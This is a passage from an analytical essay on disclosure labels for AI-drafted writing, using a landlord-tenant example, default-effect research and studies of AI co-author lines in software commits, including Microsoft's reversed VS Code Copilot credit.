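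These figures can't be used directly as a disclosure rate for AI-written emails. The surveys are mostly about colleagues and managers, and an employee who hides AI use from a manager worried about data leaks might not mind telling a customer. An influencer who hides a payment conceals a motive, while a landlord who hides his use of AI may think it's nobody's business. But the landlord has no legal duty to disclose it and very little chance of being caught, so there is no strong reason to expect him to disclose more often than influencers do.

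If landlords labelled a tenth of their AI-drafted emails, the other rates in the earlier example would hardly matter:

0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.05

About 50 tenants in 1,000 would learn that AI had drafted the email, down from 403 when landlords labelled 80%.

### Honest senders and deceivers

Senders leave out labels for different reasons. One landlord might forget. Another might think he has nothing to disclose because AI only tidied his grammar. A third might know his tenant would want to be told, but not want to look lazy. None of them means to cheat his tenant, and each might use a label if labelling were easier, if it were clearer when a label is needed, or if a label did less harm to his reputation. A tool that added the label automatically would help the first landlord most.

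A fraudster who poses as the landlord and asks for the rent to go to a new bank account has every reason to remove a label, and he can choose a tool that never adds one. Labels that senders can remove are therefore least informative about fraudsters, the senders whom recipients most need to identify.

It may even point recipients in the wrong direction. Suppose that tenants receive 2,000 emails, half of them written by AI, and that 5% of each half are fraudulent. Honest senders label 60% of their AI emails and fraudsters label none:

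| | Emails | Fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI label | 570 | 0 | 0% |
| Without a label | 1,430 | 100 | 7% |

A tenant who treats the label as a warning will be suspicious of the safest emails in her inbox. She can't safely treat it as a sign of honesty either, because if labels gained that reputation, fraudsters would start adding them, which takes only a line of text. *Unspectacular Feed* points out that a self-declared AI label is what signalling theory calls a conventional signal, which is reliable only as long as other people punish those who misuse it.

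Even if honest senders labelled every AI email, the share of fraud among the unlabelled ones would rise only from 7% to about 10%, because most of those emails would still come from honest people who wrote them without AI. To avoid losing her rent, the tenant would do better to phone the landlord on a number she already has.

Voluntary labels are more useful in honest relationships than against fraud. A tenant, for example, may want to know how much thought and effort a landlord put into an apology. It's reasonable to judge labels by how well they work in such relationships and to rely on other safeguards against fraud.

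### Reasons to disclose voluntarily

The best reason for an honest sender to disclose AI use is that someone may find out anyway. Long and colleagues found that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, and so did Schilke and Reimann.

The risk also accumulates. A landlord may leave a chatbot's opening line in an email by mistake, or two neighbours may compare apologies and find them nearly identical. If each email has an independent 2% chance of giving him away, the chance that at least one of 50 emails will do so is

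1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Once the tenant catches him hiding his use of AI, she may see his earlier emails differently, so hiding it is less attractive in a long relationship than the model implies.

A record of past disclosures could also reward honesty. *Unspectacular Feed* presents a prototype in which creators state how and why they used AI, and viewers can look up each creator's history of disclosures. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, creators said the prototype helped them explain their decisions precisely, and viewers used the histories to judge whom to trust. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the accompanying content. The test was small and used hypothetical situations, so it can't show whether creators would keep disclosing once their income depended on it.

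An ordinary sender has few ways to make "I wrote this myself" believable. One that could work without special software is a history of admitting to AI help. If a landlord has told his tenant several times that AI helped with an email, she has some reason to believe him when he says he wrote the next one alone. His earlier admissions slightly lowered her opinion of him, which makes the claim more credible than it would be from a landlord who had never admitted anything.

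Voluntary disclosure might also harm senders less as habits change, since the Airbnb participants did not penalise AI writing when they thought every host used it. If all the letting agents in a city labelled their AI-drafted emails, no agent would stand out as lazy. But the first agent to add a label would take the penalty alone while competitors left theirs unlabelled.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Zhu and Molnar's participants each saw a single email, with no human-written ones for comparison, and still penalised Alex heavily for using AI. This may be because Alex chose to use AI for a personal message, whereas the Airbnb participants were told about a tool that the site offered to every host. If so, a label such as "Our office drafts all replies with AI" might do less harm than one that describes a landlord's personal decision to use AI, but only if tenants come to see the practice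 as normal.

A sender who chooses to label a message can't expect much credit for honesty either, because voluntary disclosure also lowered trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. While that remains true, a landlord who labels his emails does so mainly because he thinks his tenant should know or expects her to find out.

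## Whether a default keeps the label on

A drafting tool could put "Drafted with AI assistance" at the foot of every draft the landlord writes with it. This is a default label, which stays unless the sender removes it. He could still hide his use of AI, and would have the same reasons to, but he would now have to remove the label to do so.

### Why people keep what they are given

People tend to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing, which researchers call the default effect. One reason is that changing the default takes effort. Deleting the label from an email takes a few seconds, but a landlord who sends thirty emails a day has to do it thirty times unless he finds the setting that stops the tool from adding it.

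People may also take a default as advice. If a company enrols new staff in a pension at 3% of pay, some will assume that an expert chose 3% for a good reason. A landlord who finds the label on by default may likewise assume that the tool's makers know what the law or good manners require.

The default can also become the reference point from which people count gains and losses, and losses usually weigh more. The same landlord could therefore leave the label off when that is the default, to avoid losing some credit for the words, and leave it on when that is the default, to avoid losing some honesty.

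### How strong the default effect is

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When participants had to sign up, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they refused, 82% stayed donors, and when they had to choose without any default, 79% said yes. Most participants seem to have been willing to donate, and having to sign up reduced the number who agreed.

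Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four countries where people had to sign up as organ donors, between 4% and 28% were registered. In seven where people counted as donors unless they refused, at least 86% were donors. Actual donations differed far less, by about 16% in one analysis, because a transplant also depends on families, doctors and hospitals. A default label could have the same weakness, since putting it on far more emails does not make tenants notice it.

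Madrian and Shea studied a much more costly decision in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). A large US company began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan, which they could leave at any time. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 37% among earlier hires with a similar length of service. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. If senders behave the same way, most who keep a default label will also keep its wording, however badly it describes what the AI did.

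*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 default studies with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was large (d = 0.68), roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing an option. But the results varied widely, and some studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

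The average may be too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 papers on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. It found an average d of 0.43 and signs of publication bias. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average of 0.04, equivalent to a gap of about two percentage points.

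That figure covers every kind of nudge, including reminders and leaflets. For the group that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive, and they noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is close to zero. Publication bias can inflate an average across studies, but it doesn't easily explain a jump as large as the one at the company Madrian and Shea studied. Still, the bias is a good reason not to expect so large a jump everywhere.

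Defaults can also fail completely. For *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment with low-income Americans filing their taxes. Some could choose to put part of their refund into savings bonds. For others, part of the refund went into bonds unless they chose otherwise. The default had no effect on saving, and the data ruled out an effect even a fifth as large as the one on participation found in studies of retirement plans. The researchers suggest that many people had already planned to spend the money.

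### From pensions to labels

A simple model helps to apply these results to labels. Suppose that a share q of senders leave any setting as they find it, and that the rest make a decision. If a share w of those who decide want a label, then

labelled when the sender must add it = (1 − q) × w

labelled when the tool adds it = q + (1 − q) × w

The difference between the two is q, so the gap in each experiment is an estimate of how many people went along with the default. If landlords who had to add the label themselves did so for 10% of their AI drafts, as influencers roughly do for paid links, a default label would have these results:

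| If senders behaved like the people in | Gap (q) | AI drafts labelled by default |
|---|---|---|
| Madrian and Shea's company | 49 points | 59% |
| Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment | 40 points | 50% |
| An average study in Jachimowicz and colleagues' analysis | About 30 points | 40% |
| Bronchetti and colleagues' tax experiment | About 0 | 10% |

With 40% of drafts labelled and the other rates from the earlier example, about 200 tenants in 1,000 would learn that AI drafted their email, up from 50:

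0.40 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.20

In the model, the default works only through inertia, but it could also change the minds of people who actively choose, if they take it as advice.

Which row fits depends mostly on how many senders already have a firm view about labels. A landlord who has never thought about them is like a new employee who hasn't read the pension leaflet, while one who is determined not to look lazy is like a taxpayer who has already decided how to spend a refund. Senders with a firm view against labels may be common, since most employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey said they hid their use of AI.

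### A default line that excuses the sender

Apple's phones add "Sent from my iPhone" to outgoing emails unless the owner changes the signature, so millions of people have sent emails with a default line about how they wrote them. In a 2012 experiment, *Sent from My iPhone*, Carr and Stefaniak showed 111 students an email with or without spelling and grammar mistakes, and with or without the phone signature. Mistakes lowered the students' opinion of the sender, but less when the email had the signature, apparently because the students blamed the small keyboard for some of the errors.

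So the owner of the phone has little reason to remove the line. It excuses typing mistakes and takes away no credit for the words, because nobody thinks that the phone composed them. "Drafted with AI assistance" does take away credit, and may take away a lot on an apology. An AI label could still work as an excuse in some emails. For example, a landlord who writes in his second language might be glad of a line saying that AI translated his message, because it explains any odd phrasing. But there are fewer mistakes to excuse as AI gets better at writing.

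Whether the landlord keeps the label also depends on how the tool lets him remove it. Suppose deleting it by hand takes three seconds, and finding the setting to turn it off for good takes five minutes. Suppose also that a label on a routine email bothers him as much as one second of work, and a label on an apology as much as a minute. If he can only delete labels by hand, he will leave the label on the email about the plumber's appointment and delete it from the apology, where his tenant would most want it.

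A permanent switch changes the sum. Turning the label off is worth the effort when

number of future emails × loss per email > effort of finding the switch

Suppose a sender loses one second for each routine email that carries a label and 60 seconds for each labeled apology, and turning the label off takes 300 seconds of effort. He needs to send more than 300 routine emails, or more than five apologies, to justify that effort. Once he turns the label off, none of his emails carry it, including those on which he hardly minded it.

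Few people make such calculations, and many never get round to changing a setting that annoys them. But a permanent switch only has to be found once. If 5% of the landlords who still had the label turned it off each month, 54% would have it after a year:

0.95¹² = 0.54

An experiment that observes a single email would miss this slow loss.

### Default labels in software

Programmers have used tools with default AI labels since at least 2024, and their work is the closest natural test of what senders do with such labels. When a programmer saves a set of changes to a project's code, the system records them as a commit, with the author's name and a short message that anyone who can see the project can read. By convention, a line at the end of the message beginning "Co-authored-by" credits other contributors.

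Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds such a line by default. According to the software blog VelvetShark, the line names whichever Claude model helped with the commit, and one setting turns it off. The blog suggests that users might turn it off because of an employer's rules, because the project is personal, or because they want to be the sole author. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for its Codex tool describes a similar line, which appears once the user enables a particular feature. The user can replace the tool's name with any other name, or leave the name blank to remove the credit.

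Microsoft's attempt to introduce a default label went badly. In March 2026 it added an option to its code editor, VS Code, to credit its AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author. The option was off at first. *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* (Rudra, 2026) reports that in April a product manager proposed turning it on for everyone and a colleague approved the change. The release notes of 29 April, *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (Microsoft, 2026), announced that Copilot would automatically be credited as a co-author when it changed a user's files.

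Developers soon found the line on work that Copilot had not touched, even when they had disabled the editor's AI features. One developer threw away Copilot's suggested message and wrote a new one, but the credit still appeared. Rudra explains that the editor added it after the user had finished the message, so nobody could see it and delete it beforehand. The employee who had approved the change apologised for turning it on without enough scrutiny. He said the team had wanted to support a feature that some customers expected and many similar tools already had.

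Microsoft corrected the false credits and turned the option off by default again. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* dates the reversal to the next version, 1.119, and reports that developers were still unhappy that the fault had reached them.

The complaints don't show that developers reject accurate labels, because many of these labels were false and senders couldn't see any of them until it was too late. Microsoft could have fixed the labels and kept them on by default. Instead it dropped the default, which suggests that a provider gains little from defending a label that annoys its customers when the people who benefit are those customers' readers.

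Users' reference points may explain why Claude Code's line has survived and Copilot's did not. Claude Code's users first saw the line as part of a new tool. VS Code's users had been making commits under their own names for years, so they experienced the label as a loss.

### What the commit records show

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) is the most direct attempt to count how often AI is credited. Kraishan searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for commit messages that mentioned AI tools, and analysed 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025. Overall, 29.5% explicitly credited AI with the work. The rate was 80.5% for commits that mentioned Claude, 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor.

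The sample can't show that four in five Claude users keep the label. Suppose that programmers make 1,000 commits with Claude Code and remove the label from 900 of them. Those 900 messages no longer mention Claude, so a search for "Claude" finds only the other 100, all of which credit the AI. The measured rate would be 100%, the same as if nobody had removed the label.

The low rates are just as hard to interpret. Most commits that mentioned Copilot gave it no credit, but Kraishan included messages such as "Adding Copilot support" in this group, and someone can write that about a product without using AI. The sample also doesn't match its description. The description set a minimum of 100 stars (users' bookmarks) per project, but 92.8% of the commits came from projects with fewer.

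Kraishan attributes the contrast between tools to different cultures among their users and to Anthropic's emphasis on transparency. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds the credit automatically, while for nearly all of this period Copilot users had to type it. The timing fits this explanation, since explicit credits rose from close to zero in early 2024 to about 40% of the sample by late 2025, and the earliest Claude Code commits in a separate census date from March 2025. If this is right, much of the apparent rise in openness comes from programmers leaving the default credit in place.

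The census in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) covers more than 180 million code repositories, which store projects' files. It offers a rough check on whether people keep the label, because a project set up for Claude usually contains a configuration file that remains even if its commits carry no label. Of 21,078 projects with such files, 63.6% also had commits that showed Claude's involvement. In the other 36.4%, people may have turned the label off, or they may have set up the tool and hardly used it. A single labelled commit put a project in the first group, so the figure doesn't show how many commits kept their label.

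Tools without a default line leave far fewer traces. In the census data from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects but signs of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor's file was in 28,909 projects, but their searches found no commits crediting it. Projects choose their tools for many reasons, so this isn't an experiment, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from a default effect.

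*Between the Commits* (2026) is less encouraging. It describes 205 repositories whose owners had logged their sessions with AI programming tools, and in 57.1% of them no commit counted as AI-authored. But half of the repositories had eight or fewer logged sessions, and a session can end without producing any code worth saving.

### When projects ask for disclosure

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, examined all the pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 19 scientific software projects between January and September 2026, so their sample was not selected for mentioning AI. The median share of pull requests that disclosed the use of AI was 0.43% among the quantum computing projects and 4.56% among the eight other scientific projects.

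All eight of those other projects ask contributors to declare AI use on a form they fill in with each proposal, compared with three of the eleven quantum projects. Asking may help, but in the median project of the eight, about 95% of proposals still disclosed nothing. Nobody knows how many of those proposals involved AI. In a survey that Li and colleagues also report, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI said they used it for quantum computing tasks, but the respondents were not the same people as the contributors.

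One person can dominate such figures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits. This pattern is consistent with a programmer leaving a default switched on, although the maintainer could also be unusually conscientious.

Students disclose more when their grades are at stake. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a design course at Cornell Tech that required students to declare any use of AI. In the 2025 class, the documentation in 66% of active project repositories named an AI tool, and in 42% it described what the AI had contributed. Yet Parreira and colleagues found no automatic co-author lines in any year's commits. The students may have turned them off, or they may have copied code from a chat window and committed it themselves, in which case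 no tool could have added one. The landlord who pastes a draft into his email program unintentionally avoids a default label in the same way.

Some projects give programmers a strong reason to remove the line. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found rules on AI in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 22% discouraged AI use altogether. The drawing program Aseprite refuses code "generated by AI or co-authored by AI", so leaving the default line in would give it grounds to reject a contribution. In projects that require disclosure, the default line saves contributors from having to write one.

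### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often people turn off a default AI label in software or email, because researchers rarely know which unlabelled items AI helped produce.

Detection software doesn't make up for a missing label. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the credits from known AI commits and tested whether software could pick them out among millions of others. AI messages were much longer, with a median of 73 words for Claude Code in a typical project against 10 for people. But at best, 33% of the commits that the software flagged were known AI commits. Some of the rest may have been AI work whose authors had removed the credit, and nobody can tell how many. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that tools should record AI's involvement when the commit is made, since nobody can reliably detect it later.

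A missing co-author line doesn't prove that someone deliberately removed it either. Programmers often merge several commits into one, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that this can lose the co-author lines.

The providers could easily answer the question. Anthropic could report what share of Claude Code's users have turned the credit off and how that share changes over time. Microsoft's reversal created a natural experiment, because the default changed in three consecutive releases while the users stayed largely the same. If Microsoft could first exclude the false credits, it could compare Copilot credits before, during and after the change to see how many people kept the line while it was on by default.

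Even a good figure for how often programmers keep the label on would probably be too optimistic for messages like the landlord's apology. Programmers seem to lose little by crediting AI. In Kraishan's data, proposals that explicitly credited AI drew 21% more comments, and a larger share of those comments were questions, but the tone stayed close to neutral. Readers can also test whether code works, whatever its origin, while a tenant can't test whether the landlord is sorry.

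### What silence means under four designs

A default affects how many emails have a label and what a recipient can infer from an email without one. Four designs are possible: the sender has to add the label, the tool adds it but lets the sender delete it, the tool lets the sender delete it but keeps a record of the deletion, or the tool adds a label that the sender cannot remove.

Take the earlier example in which AI drafts half of all landlords' emails and only AI drafts carry labels, and suppose that every label arrives. If r is the share of AI drafts with a label, the chance that AI drafted an unlabelled email is

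P(AI | no label) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

The first two rates below come from the model of inertia with an average default effect. The last two are invented.

| Design | AI drafts labelled | Chance that AI drafted an unlabelled email | Why an AI draft has no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender must add it | 10% | 47% | He never thought about it, or decided against it |
| On, but removable | 40% | 38% | He removed it |
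| Removable, with a record | 60% | 29% | He removed it and accepted the risk |
| Not removable | 90% | 9% | He copied the text elsewhere or used another tool |

Without any labels, the chance that the landlord wrote the apology would be 50%, so when senders must add the label themselves, the tenant learns almost nothing from its absence. An ordinary default helps only modestly, and she would still be unwise to assume that her landlord wrote an unlabelled apology.

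The default matters more if the tenant later finds out that AI wrote the message. In the model, 30 of every 100 landlords who use AI leave the setting alone, 10 choose to label and 60 choose not to. When landlords must add the label themselves, 90 send unlabelled drafts, but 30 of those never made a decision, so the tenant can reasonably give her landlord the benefit of the doubt. When the tool adds the label, only the 60 who removed it send unlabelled drafts, so a missing label points to a deliberate choice. A landlord who foresees this has another reason to leave the label on.

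This inference works only if the tenant knows which tool her landlord uses and that it adds labels, and she usually knows neither. It also fails if the sender never saw the label, as in VS Code. If a tool shows the label in the draft, senders will probably remove more labels than if it adds the label after they send the message, but they will have had a chance to correct the labels that remain.

A record of removals is useful to the tenant only if she can consult it. China requires providers to keep a log of unlabelled text, which comes closest to this design, but she cannot see it. The log may deter a fraudster who fears an investigation. It will hardly deter a landlord who wants his apology about a ceiling to make him seem more thoughtful than he is, because no official will investigate it. If the email program told the tenant that the sender had removed an AI notice, that message would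 itself be an AI label, so removing the notice would achieve nothing.

Recipients can learn the most from a missing label if senders can't remove labels, but a tool can prevent removal only while it controls the message. A permanent label could work for an AI agent that sends emails itself, which EU law already requires to identify itself. It can't work for a draft on the landlord's screen, because he can copy or retype the words. He can also switch to a provider that doesn't add a label. If 60% of landlords wanted to avoid the label and half of those switched, only 70% of AI drafts would carry it, and the chance that AI drafted an unlabelled email would rise from 9% to 23%. Providers that compete for customers have little reason to be the first to impose such a label.

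A permanent label also has to be accurate. VS Code's broadest setting added the credit after any use of AI, including automatically completing a few words. An email program with the same rule would soon label nearly everything its users sent. The landlord who wrote his own apology and accepted one suggested word would be unable to remove the label.
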